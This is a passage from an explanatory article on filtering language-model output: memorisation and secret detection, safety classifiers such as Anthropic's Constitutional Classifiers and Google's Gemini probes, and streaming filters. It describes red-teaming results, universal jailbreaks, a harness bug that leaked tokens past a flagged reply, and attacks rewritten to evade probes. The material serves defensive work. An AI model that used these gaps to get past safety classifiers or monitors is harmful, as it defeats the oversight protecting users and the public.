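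GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has the best-known filter of this kind. In June 2022, GitHub gave users the option to block suggestions of at least 150 characters that match public code, ignoring whitespace (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022). GitHub said at the time that the filter would also catch "near matches" (quoted in Ippolito and colleagues), but it kept the exact method secret.

Blocking did not suit everyone, and in 2023 GitHub began testing an alternative that shows the user where the matching code appears and under what licence (GitHub, 2023). Copilot now either discards a match or shows it with a reference, depending on the user's settings. Some Copilot products can't block matches, so they show references instead. According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub,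 and finds matches for under 1% of suggestions.

A match doesn't prove that the model copied a particular file. GitHub suggests testing the feature with FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise that many programmers have solved in nearly the same way.

The filter is useful for avoiding licence problems but offers little protection against leaked keys. A key is much shorter than 150 characters, so the filter is unlikely to recognise one in otherwise new code. GitHub also rebuilds the index only every few months, and the index may lack code from repositories deleted before the latest rebuild. If a programmer publishes a key by mistake and then deletes the repository, the key can disappear from the index while a model trained earlier can still reproduce it.

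### Near-copies

The main objection to exact matching is that it misses near-copies, which models also produce. When Ippolito and colleagues counted any continuation that closely resembled the original, they measured more memorisation, up to twice as much in the worst case. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share, and counted anything above 0.75. They warn that this cut-off may include texts a person wouldn't call copies and miss some that a person would.

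A newer study, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), found a larger gap. The researchers gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from that data. They checked whether the model's next 50 tokens matched the original exactly or with at most five tokens changed, added or removed.

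| How the researchers counted | Exact copies | Exact and near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| The model's most likely continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Any continuation with a total chance of at least 1 in 1,000 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The second row gives minimum figures, because the search can't cover every possible near-copy. The rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia articles written after the model's training, so the model wasn't simply guessing predictable text. The gap between exact copies and near-copies grew with model size.

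Some near-copies are easy to catch. The researchers found 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that counted as extractable from Meta's Llama 2 70B only when near-copies were included. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash. A filter that ignores spaces, punctuation and capitalization in each lookup would catch copies that differ only in these ways.

Exact matching can miss a reply even when it copies a private text perfectly. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites evidence that models can complete some texts word for word without having seen that exact wording in training. This may happen because the training data contained several slightly different versions. Ippolito and colleagues also showed that users can deliberately get memorised text past exact-match filters, including Copilot's.

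How much near-copies matter depends on what the filter protects. An access key with one wrong character is useless to a thief, but a medical note with a few changed words still reveals the patient's illness.

### Rewriting and fuzzy matching

One remedy is to rewrite the copied passage instead of changing single tokens. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes BloomScrub, which looks up every run of 25 characters in a Bloom filter and joins neighbouring matches into longer quotes. If a quote is too long, a second model rewrites the reply and BloomScrub checks it again. If a long quote remains after several attempts, the user gets a refusal.

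The researchers tested BloomScrub on a model they had fine-tuned on news articles, which made copying much more common than usual. Without protection, about 20% of replies contained a quote of over 100 characters. BloomScrub cut this to 0.1% or less on both news collections. Quotes of over 50 characters remained in 10.9% of replies on one collection and 5.6% on the other. Many were names that no rewrite could shorten, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints". Replacing those replies with refusals removed the remaining quotes too. MemFree left more of the original wording in place, and it occasionally dropped word endings or added stray spaces. But BloomScrub needs at least one more model run for each reply it rewrites, and its guarantee covers only exact quotes.

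Fuzzy matching searches for similar text directly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage method for code. First, a small model turns each piece of code into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar pieces get similar lists, and a database returns the 100 pieces whose lists are nearest to that of the language model's output. An older method called Winnowing then compares these pieces with the output. It hashes every run of five characters, keeps the lowest hash in each group of four neighbours, and measures how many of the kept hashes two pieces of code share.

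The test was to find the source of a code fragment among 100,000 candidates, including fragments with renamed variables. A search scored 100 if the true source came first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on. The table gives average scores.

| Fragment length in tokens | Exact matching | Winnowing alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| 30 | 39.2 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| 60 | 44.3 | 84.2 | 89.6 |
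| 120 | 53.4 | 91.3 | 95.4 |

Exact matching does worse because each renamed variable interrupts the match. Apparently, all the fragments used to test it had gone through the renaming procedure, compared with half of those used to test the other methods. But renaming barely affected the other methods' scores, so this difference in the tests can't explain most of the gap.

*OLMoTrace* (2025) finds the training documents that contain exact matches for parts of an OLMo model's reply. According to Gurioli and colleagues, it takes 4.5 seconds per query on average, which is acceptable for an audit but slow for a filter that delays every reply. The two-stage search should take only milliseconds even with billions of files, although the researchers extrapolated that figure from smaller collections.

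The system is a search tool and would need more work to become a filter. It always returns the most similar code it can find, even if the model copied nothing, so a developer would have to choose a similarity cut-off for blocking. It also does worst on the shortest fragments, which are about the length of a phone number or a key.

### Detecting recall inside the model

A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, can look for signs that the model is reciting memorised text. It doesn't need to search the training data and may be less sensitive to small changes in wording. Patel and Wang (2024) report in a workshop paper, *Preventing Memorized Completions Through White-Box Filtering*, that such probes needed fewer examples and fewer parameters than classifiers that read only the text, and worked better on new kinds of text. When a probe flagged a reply as memorised,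 they rejected the reply and generated a new one.

*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) reports that probes detected memorisation with 99.9% accuracy on Pythia 1B, an open model. Slonski started with 100 memorised texts, such as speeches, Bible passages and licences, and paired each with a similar text that the model hadn't memorised. A single activation separated the memorised tokens from the others with 99% accuracy. He then used one such activation to label two million tokens from a larger dataset and trained the probes on those labels.

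The 99.9% result is limited evidence, because the probes were tested on data from the same set they were trained on. It shows that they can reproduce labels assigned by one activation, and Slonski had removed many doubtful cases by keeping only runs of at least ten tokens with the same label. The original texts were also famous passages that appear in many places, so the test doesn't show that a probe would detect a phone number that appeared in three emails.

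Slonski also suppressed recitation by changing the model's activations. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) develops this idea and uses a probe to determine when to intervene, so that the rest of the output changes as little as possible.

A probe for memorised text would flag a famous speech as readily as a home address, so it can't replace a detector for personal data. But the two might work well together. If the detector finds an address and the probe indicates that the text is memorised, the address probably came from the training data and not from the user's message. None of these studies tested that combination.

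### Who can use these methods

| Method | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Rejecting copied replies, or rewriting them | The training data, or a Bloom filter made from it |
| MemFree | The same, plus control over how the model chooses tokens |
| Fuzzy matching | The training data |
| Probe | The model's internal activations |
| List of known secrets | The secrets |

The company that trained a model can use all of these methods. Anyone who runs an open model can use a probe, but can compare replies with the training data only if the data is public too. Customers of a commercial model usually can't do either. They can still compare code with public repositories, because GitHub offers its matching service to other AI tools. In principle, a model's developer could also give customers a Bloom filter of the training data without handing over the text.

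Those without the training data can check replies against a list of what they want to protect, such as their own keys, passwords and staff phone numbers. Zhang and colleagues' detector already works this way with news articles. It needs only the finished reply and a filter built from any chosen text. A list that includes the password "summer2026" would catch it, while an entropy test misses it.

The filter should store hashes of the company's secrets, because an intruder who found a plain list would have every secret. It hashes each word of a reply the same way and redacts any word whose hash is on the list. With 32-byte hashes, 50,000 secrets take up 1.6 megabytes, which is small enough that the filter doesn't need a Bloom filter, which would produce false positives. At the lookup speed Ippolito and colleagues measured, checking a 200-word reply would take about a millisecond. To catch a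 key inside a web address, the filter would have to start at every character and try every length of secret on the list. For a reply of 1,200 characters and secrets of 20 different lengths, that means 24,000 lookups and about 120 milliseconds.

Ordinary hashes protect long random keys well but phone numbers badly, because an intruder can hash all ten million seven-digit numbers in seconds and see which ones are on the list. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret value, which the company should store separately from the list.

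The company also has to update the list whenever a key changes and leave out passwords that are ordinary words, such as "welcome", because the filter would redact the word from every reply that used it. The list can't include a stranger's phone number that the model memorised from the web, because the company doesn't know that number.

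## Running a safety classifier on the reply

Some replies are harmful because of the advice they give, and a developer needs a safety classifier to catch them. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot, "My twins are three. Can I leave them at home alone overnight?" and the model replies, "Yes, they'll be fine until morning." A search for personal data, secrets or protected text would miss this reply because it contains none of them.

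### Why check the reply when the prompt has passed

The question about the twins should pass any check on prompts, because the parent needs to hear that the answer is no. The question leads to harm only if the model answers it incorrectly. A reply classifier can read the answer, whereas a prompt classifier would have to predict the mistake from the question.

Checking replies also allows useful answers on risky subjects. If someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a good answer is a warning that could prevent an accident. A prompt filter has to allow or block the question before the model replies. A reply filter can allow the warning but block an answer that goes on to explain how to make a poisonous gas on purpose. If the model refuses a harmful request, the reply filter has nothing to block.

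As with detectors for personal data, a prompt check and a reply check work best together if they miss different cases. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compare their filters to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where something gets through only if the holes line up. They trained their prompt classifier partly to block attempts to get around the reply classifier.

### Four designs

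| Design | What it reads | What it returns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that writes a verdict | Any text the developer puts in its prompt | Words such as "unsafe" | Reading the text, then writing the verdict token by token |
| Classification head | The reply, or any other text | A score | Reading the text |
| Exchange classifier | The prompt and the reply together | A verdict or a score | Reading both texts |
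| Probe | The activations of the model writing the reply | A score for each token | Almost nothing |

These designs can overlap. An exchange classifier is defined by what it reads, so it can write a verdict or use a classification head.

A written verdict is the easiest design to set up. The developer gives a language model the rules and the reply, asks whether the reply breaks them, and has ordinary software read the answer. The developer can change the rules by editing the prompt. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, was an early model built for this job. It reads a prompt or a reply and writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the category of any violation. A written verdict has no cut-off to adjust, so if the filter blocks too much, the developer has to change the prompt or use a different model.

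A developer can turn a language model into a safety classifier by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a classification head, which returns a number. The classifier doesn't have to write anything, and the developer can choose to block replies that score at least 0.5 or only those that score at least 0.9. OpenAI's Privacy Filter also uses a classification head, but to label tokens.

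Of the text-based designs, only an exchange classifier can reliably catch the reply about the twins, because it reads the question as well. "Yes, they'll be fine until morning" is good advice if the question is about bread dough, and a classifier that reads only the reply can't distinguish the two cases. The same weakness led the Jev classifier to block an answer about judo.

A probe adds little computation because it reads activations the main model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much less a probe needs than a separate classifier. A language model needs about two calculations per parameter for each token, so a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs eight billion. A probe attached to a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, which is roughly 21,000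 times fewer.

The same rule of thumb gives a rough estimate of how much computation the other designs add. If the main model has 27 billion parameters and a classifier with 4 billion reads all the same text, the classifier adds 4/27, or about 15%, to the main model's computation. A classifier as large as the main model would double the total computation.

A probe takes little compute, but like the probes for memorised text, it is unavailable to most customers of commercial models. The developer also has to train a new probe for each model, because every model has different activations, but can often keep a classifier that reads text when the main model changes.

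### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how such a filter develops. Its Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop people from using its Claude models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company worried most about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on most questions in a field. A jailbreak that works only once is much less dangerous, because someone without expertise would need many correct answers in a row to build a weapon.

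The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain English that describes what the model may and may not help with. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, for example, and helping someone obtain restricted chemicals is not. Sharma and colleagues used the rules to generate training data:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions for every category in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
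3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples, and adds known styles of jailbreak.
4. The researchers mix in ordinary harmless text, so that the classifiers learn to leave it alone.

The company can cover a new danger by adding a rule and generating new examples. The list of permitted subjects matters as much as the list of forbidden ones, because without it the classifiers refuse too many harmless requests.

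The 2025 system had two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The prompt classifier predicted a verdict as its next token. The reply classifier had a classification head that returned a score after every token, so it could stop a reply partway through.

For the first test, the researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype (red-teaming) and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of details that an unguarded model would give. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

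One report seemed to succeed, until the researchers found a bug in the software around the classifier that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged a reply. An audit of a filter should therefore test what reaches the reader as well as the classifier's score.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers trained a new pair of classifiers for chemical weapons only. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in automated tests on jailbreaks absent from the training data, successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%. Computing costs rose by 23.7%, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, about one extra in every 260 requests.

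These results come from different versions of the system. The 3,000 hours of human attacks targeted the strict prototype, while the drawbacks and the 4.4% figure were measured on the milder version that followed. People also attacked a later version in a public contest, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

### Reading the question with the answer

Further tests showed that judging the prompt and the reply separately left gaps. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small commercial model. It checks the prompt first, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the main model writes, judging each batch together with the prompt and the earlier part of the reply. The software stores earlier results so that the classifier doesn't have to reprocess the preceding text with each batch.

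In new red-teaming tests, attackers found serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier less than half as often as in the older system. But the exchange classifier used 50% more compute, because the older system checked replies with a smaller model.

### Cutting the cost with a cascade

Nearly all requests to a chatbot are harmless, so running an expensive classifier on each of them wastes most of the money. A cascade runs a cheap classifier on everything and an expensive one only on the exchanges that the cheap one flags. If the cheap stage costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive stage costs c₂, and a share r of the traffic goes on to the expensive stage, the average cost is

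cost = c₁ + r · c₂

Every exchange incurs c₁, and a share r incurs c₂ as well.

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic went through both. If the second stage's compute, c₂, is set to 1, the average is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of this average, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

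By the same formula, halving the cost of the cheap stage would lower the total cost from 0.433 to 0.267, while halving the escalated share to 5% would lower it only to 0.383.

The whole system used 5.4 times less computing than the single exchange classifier. Most of the saving came from a newer, more efficient version of the compute-intensive classifier, which cut computing to a third on its own. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. The formula predicts 2.3, so the real cascade probably used some computing that the formula leaves out.

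A cascade can tolerate false alarms in its low-compute first stage because the user never notices them. Misses are more serious because the second stage never checks an exchange that the first has cleared. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges, the whole cascade can catch at most 95%. Anthropic therefore set the first stage's cut-off low enough to flag the vast majority of the harmful examples it had collected in earlier tests.

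### How a probe scores a reply

Anthropic's next step was to replace the cheap stage with a probe. For each token, the probe calculates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W · ψₜ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

ψₜ is the list of the main model's activations at token t, taken from all its layers. W contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds everything up. The result, z, can be any number, and σ turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives 50%. During training, the software adjusts W and b until the probabilities fit a large set of labelled exchanges.

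A probe that acted on each token's score separately would stop many harmless replies. Suppose a harmless token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring high enough to stop the reply, perhaps because it is a rare chemical term. The probe would then stop about 10% of harmless 1,000-token replies.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore average z over a sliding window of the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

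They use M = 16. The table shows what this does to two invented replies.

| Last 16 values of z | Probability from the last token alone | Probability from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen of −3, then one of +8 | 99.97% | 9% |
| Sixteen of +2 | 88% | 88% |

In the first reply, the average is (8 − 45) / 16, or −2.3, so one odd token can't stop the reply. In the second, every token's score has the same sign, so averaging doesn't change the result. Averaging also makes the classifier slower to react. If a reply turns from harmless (−3) to harmful (+2), the average doesn't rise above 0 until the tenth harmful token. The best window in Anthropic's tests was about 16 tokens, and both shorter and longer ones let more attacks through.

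In daily use, the filter replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which is a weighted average of the newest value and the previous average. This works in much the same way but stores only one number per reply instead of the last 16 values.

Training is also difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful reply may begin with several harmless sentences. If two replies share the same opening and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the predicted probability of harm for that opening towards 50%. The researchers avoided this by weighting each token in proportion to e^z̄, so a token with an average of +2 counts about 150 times as much as one with −3. The harmless opening of a harmful reply then has little effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless reply has a large effect.

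On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe let 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did better than the small classifier previously used as the low-compute stage and almost as well as the classifier that needs more compute. It wrongly flagged more harmless science questions, but this matters less in a cascade because a second classifier checks the flagged questions.

The probe and the text classifier also tended to make different mistakes, so the final system combines them. The probe watches every exchange. If its score passes a cut-off, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the software calculates

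z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

If the probe returns +3 for a chemistry student's question and the classifier returns −5, the result is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, a probability of 35%. With a cut-off of 50%, the student gets the answer.

The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The probe itself uses almost no compute, so the cascade formula gives about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues measured the same reduction.

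### Results of the 2026 system

The red-teaming in 2026 worked much as before, with eight questions instead of ten and rewards of up to $35,000. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack method got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The "expected" column gives the result for each system if attackers had succeeded at the same rate as against the first one.

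| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Expected at the first system's rate | Computing, compared with the first system | Requests refused in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 4.2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 10.6 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
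| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.7 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities, compared with about 18 expected at the first system's rate. This is fairly good evidence that reading the prompt and reply together helps. Ranking the newer systems is much harder. Cunningham and colleagues call the last one the most robust, but it had one vulnerability against an expected 3.7, and luck could explain a good part of that difference. The test conditions also differed, since the four systems guarded different Claude models, and for the last two the researchers replaced half the questions and showed attackers how their answers would be graded.

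No attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A reward programme that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

According to Anthropic, the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

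How much the refusal rate fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic tried the final system on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of them. The company describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the older design refused only 0.073% when the researchers rebuilt it for their comparison, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than either of the two before it.

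Anthropic's announcement also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries were presumably real attempts to get dangerous information, and the number depends on how common such attempts are. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and only 0.05% was refused, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe had flagged.

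### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design at Google, which uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google used the findings in the probes that now run on its public Gemini models. The researchers tested only prompts and left replies for later work, but a probe processes activations in the same way whether the user or the model wrote the text.

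Their main difficulty was long prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, such as a large codebase, and a harmful request may take up only a few dozen of them. A simple probe averages its token scores over the whole prompt. If 50 tokens score +5 and the other 900,000 score −3, the average is −2.9996, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

One remedy is to use the highest moving average anywhere in the prompt. This finds the harmful passage, but it makes false alarms more likely in long prompts, because a prompt with 900,000 tokens has about 900,000 averages and any of them could trigger one. The probe that Google's researchers selected for further tests computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, using learned weights, and takes the highest. The table compares it with the simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that read each prompt and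 wrote a verdict.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Attacks missed after another model rewrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, average of the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Simple probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The selected probe handles long prompts about as well as Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It does much worse on attacks that another model has rewritten to avoid detection, partly because the researchers chose the cut-off by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked well but cost 22 times as much.

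Google's cascade allows prompts whose probe score is below one cut-off, blocks those above a second, higher cut-off, and sends only those in between to Flash. It made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide. Anthropic's system never blocks on the probe's score alone, and it still uses that score after the second classifier has processed the exchange.

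The two companies differ on how far a probe can be trusted against a determined attacker. Anthropic argues that its probes are harder to fool, because a prompt that changes what a model writes may not change its internal activations. Kramár and colleagues at Google say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter. The subjects the probes screen for may explain part of the disagreement. A request for help with a cyberattack can look almost the same as a request for help defending a network, and both resemble everyday programming. Few people have an ordinary reason to ask about making nerve agents. Another possible reason is that Anthropic's probes read every layer of the model, and they did worse in its tests when they read fewer. Google's probes read one layer, and Google did not test a probe that reads them all.

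### Stopping, trying again or switching models

The simplest way to handle a flagged reply is to block it and show a short refusal. The system can instead generate a new reply, which works well for accidents such as the bad advice about the twins. Regeneration is riskier when the user wants the harmful answer, because each attempt is another chance for a harmful reply to get past the filter. If the filter misses 5% of harmful replies and the misses are independent, five harmful attempts give a 23% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.95⁵). A developer should limit the number of attempts and refuse after the last one.

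The third option is to pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic introduced this on a large scale in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, the first model in its most powerful class that it released to everyone. Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5 when the classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable 5's abilities by training another model on its answers.

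The reasoning is that the danger depends on how much a model can add to what an attacker already knows. A weaker model adds less, so it can answer questions that would be too risky for the stronger one. A false alarm also does less harm to the user, since a biology student, for example, gets a good answer from Opus instead of a refusal. Anthropic can therefore set a stricter cut-off.

At launch, Fable 5's filters sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus, and Anthropic admitted that they were stricter than it would like. It said only that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of requests in the earlier trial, because one session can contain many requests. At 0.05% per request, a session of 20 requests would have about a 1% chance of at least one flag. The rate for Fable 5 may well have been higher, since its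 filters covered a much wider range of subjects.

An outside reward programme produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks completely preventing such jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it tries to make them slow and expensive enough to notice in time. To help detect them, it keeps all traffic on its most powerful models for 30 days, including that of business customers. When a company redacts personal data from the replies its users see, these records still contain the original text.

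Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August. Work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology, remained off limits.

Anthropic now sends blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5 and requests about attacking computer systems to Opus 4.8. It gives no answer to attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. If the user switches back to Fable in the same conversation, the original request is still there and may trigger the filter again.

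Developers who use Anthropic's models in their own programs have to set up the switch to a second model themselves. Without it, a blocked request returns a response marked as successful that contains no answer, only a code for why the text ended. A program that doesn't check for this code may show its user an empty reply. If the block comes partway through a reply, the developer pays for the prompt and the text written so far, and then for the second model's answer.

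### Anthropic's pause on new releases

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced ones), as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the pause will last until the company has developed better internal flagging systems. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) gives the broader aim as making sure that safety and security keep up with the pace of development.

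Amodei announced a second delay in the same essay, separate from the pause on releases, which concerns who can use a model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment.

Fable 5's history suggests why Anthropic would wait for better filters instead of releasing a new model with stricter ones. Anthropic had already tried blocking most biology and chemistry requests, but removed most of those blocks within two months because they stopped too much legitimate work. A stronger model would make missed requests more dangerous and false alarms more harmful to the scientists and security experts who have the most to gain from the model.

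## Filtering a reply while it is being streamed

An output filter is most accurate when it can check the whole reply, but a streaming chatbot starts showing the reply long before it is finished. A developer can hold back the whole reply until the filter has checked it, release it in chunks after checking each one, or show each token immediately and check it afterwards. The first two approaches are called synchronous filtering, and the third is called asynchronous filtering.

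| Method | What the reader sees while the model writes | Can the filter mask a phone number? | Unwanted text that can reach the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole reply | Nothing | Yes | Only what the filter misses |
| Release checked chunks | A new chunk after each check | Yes, if it still holds the whole number | Also the start of a passage that only later turns out to be harmful |
| Show text at once | Every token immediately | No | Everything written before the filter stops the stream |

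### What Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA promise

By default, Microsoft and Amazon check each chunk of a reply before releasing it. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the service collects text in a buffer, runs the filter on it, and either releases the chunk or blocks it and returns an error. Microsoft recommends this mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

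Microsoft's asynchronous mode sends each token straight to the reader. Microsoft guarantees that the signal to stop will come within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words) of the offending text, which is enough room for a dozen home addresses. Microsoft suggests this mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants. It also warns that if the filter flags copyrighted text late, the customer may lose Microsoft's protection against copyright claims.

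In a sample stream in Microsoft's documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the words start arriving immediately. The filter then sends a message rating characters 65 to 1,056 as safe for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but its next message reports protected material and ends the stream. In both messages, the value `check_offset`, which gives the position up to which all checks have finished, is still 65. A program should rely on that value rather than treat the first message as an all-clear.

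Amazon's asynchronous mode also sends text immediately and blocks later chunks once the filter finds a problem. But it can't mask sensitive information, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. A better detector wouldn't help, because text such as a phone number has already reached the reader when the detector runs, and blocking later chunks doesn't remove it.

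NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from NVIDIA, has the opposite default. When a developer turns on streaming with output checks, readers get each chunk before the check runs unless the developer sets `stream_first` to false, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. One sample configuration runs a personal-data check with immediate display switched on. That filter can end the stream after a phone number appears, but it can't hide the number. The setting is worth checking early in an audit of any system built with this toolkit.

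### A phone number split across two chunks

A filter that checks text before releasing it can still miss a phone number that is split between two chunks. Suppose the filter receives the sentence "Call her at home on 555-0142 before six." in chunks of 25 characters and searches each chunk for three digits, a hyphen and four digits. The first chunk ends with "555-0" and the second begins with "142", so the filter finds no match in either and releases the whole number.

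| Filter | Released after chunk 1 | Released after chunk 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks each chunk alone | Call her at home on 555-0 | 142 before six. |
| Rereads the end of the previous chunk | Call her at home on 555-0 | Nothing, because the filter stops the stream |
| Rereads, and holds back eight characters | Call her at home | on {PHONE} before six. |

Neither chunk contains a complete phone number, so the naive filter finds no match and the reader gets all seven digits. An eight-character number is split whenever it starts in one of the last seven positions of a chunk. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives 50 characters as the default interval between checks on Amazon's agents. If a filter checked each 50-character chunk alone, 7 in 50 of these phone numbers would be split, or 14%. Card numbers written with spaces have 19 characters, so 18 in 50 would be split, or 36%.

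Larger chunks split fewer numbers, but the reader waits longer for each chunk. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, and warns that chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay but risk missing violations that span two chunks.

NVIDIA's toolkit also rechecks the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk along with each new one. This lets it detect the number split across two chunks. Because the reader already has those 50 tokens, the filter can stop the stream before the last three digits appear, but it can't mask the first four.

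To mask the number, the filter has to hold some text back. It masks every complete match in its buffer, then releases everything except the last eight characters. An unfinished phone number can take up at most seven of these, and holding the eighth lets the filter wait to check whether another digit follows. For other items, the developer can hold back as many characters as there are in the longest item the filter has to catch.

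The filter still needs to reread some released text, or it may make new mistakes. If it has already released "7305-2" from the order number 7305-2218-4466-9102, the buffer starts with "218-4466", which has the same format as a phone number.

Some secrets are so long that always holding back enough text to contain one is impractical. A private encryption key can have more than 1,500 characters, which is longer than many replies. But such keys usually begin with a standard header line, so the filter can release text normally until it detects the header. Similarly, a phone-number filter only needs to hold text back from the first digit onwards, so it doesn't delay ordinary prose.

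### Detectors that need to read ahead

A pattern can match a phone number on its own, but a trained detector may depend on the words that follow. Suppose the model writes, "Try 555-0142. That's her home number, so don't call late." A filter that has to decide about the number before the model writes the second sentence can't use the clue that the number is private. OpenAI's Privacy Filter found far fewer phone numbers in tests without such a clue.

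The buffer therefore has to hold the longest item plus the following text that the detector needs. With Privacy Filter, text up to 1,024 tokens later can affect a label. Only a buffer of that size would guarantee the same result as checking the finished reply, but it would delay most replies until they were complete.

A developer can find a more practical length by running the detector on saved replies in which someone has marked the personal data, cutting the text off at different distances after each marked item. Suppose the detector finds 60% of the marked items with no following text, 78% with 10 tokens, 84% with 20 and 85% with 40. Twenty tokens then give nearly all the benefit. If the longest phone number takes five tokens, the buffer must hold 25, about the length of a sentence.

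### Classifiers made for partial replies

Harmful advice has no maximum length, so a safety classifier can't use the same method and has to judge the reply repeatedly as it grows. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that does this after every sentence, and other classifiers score every token.

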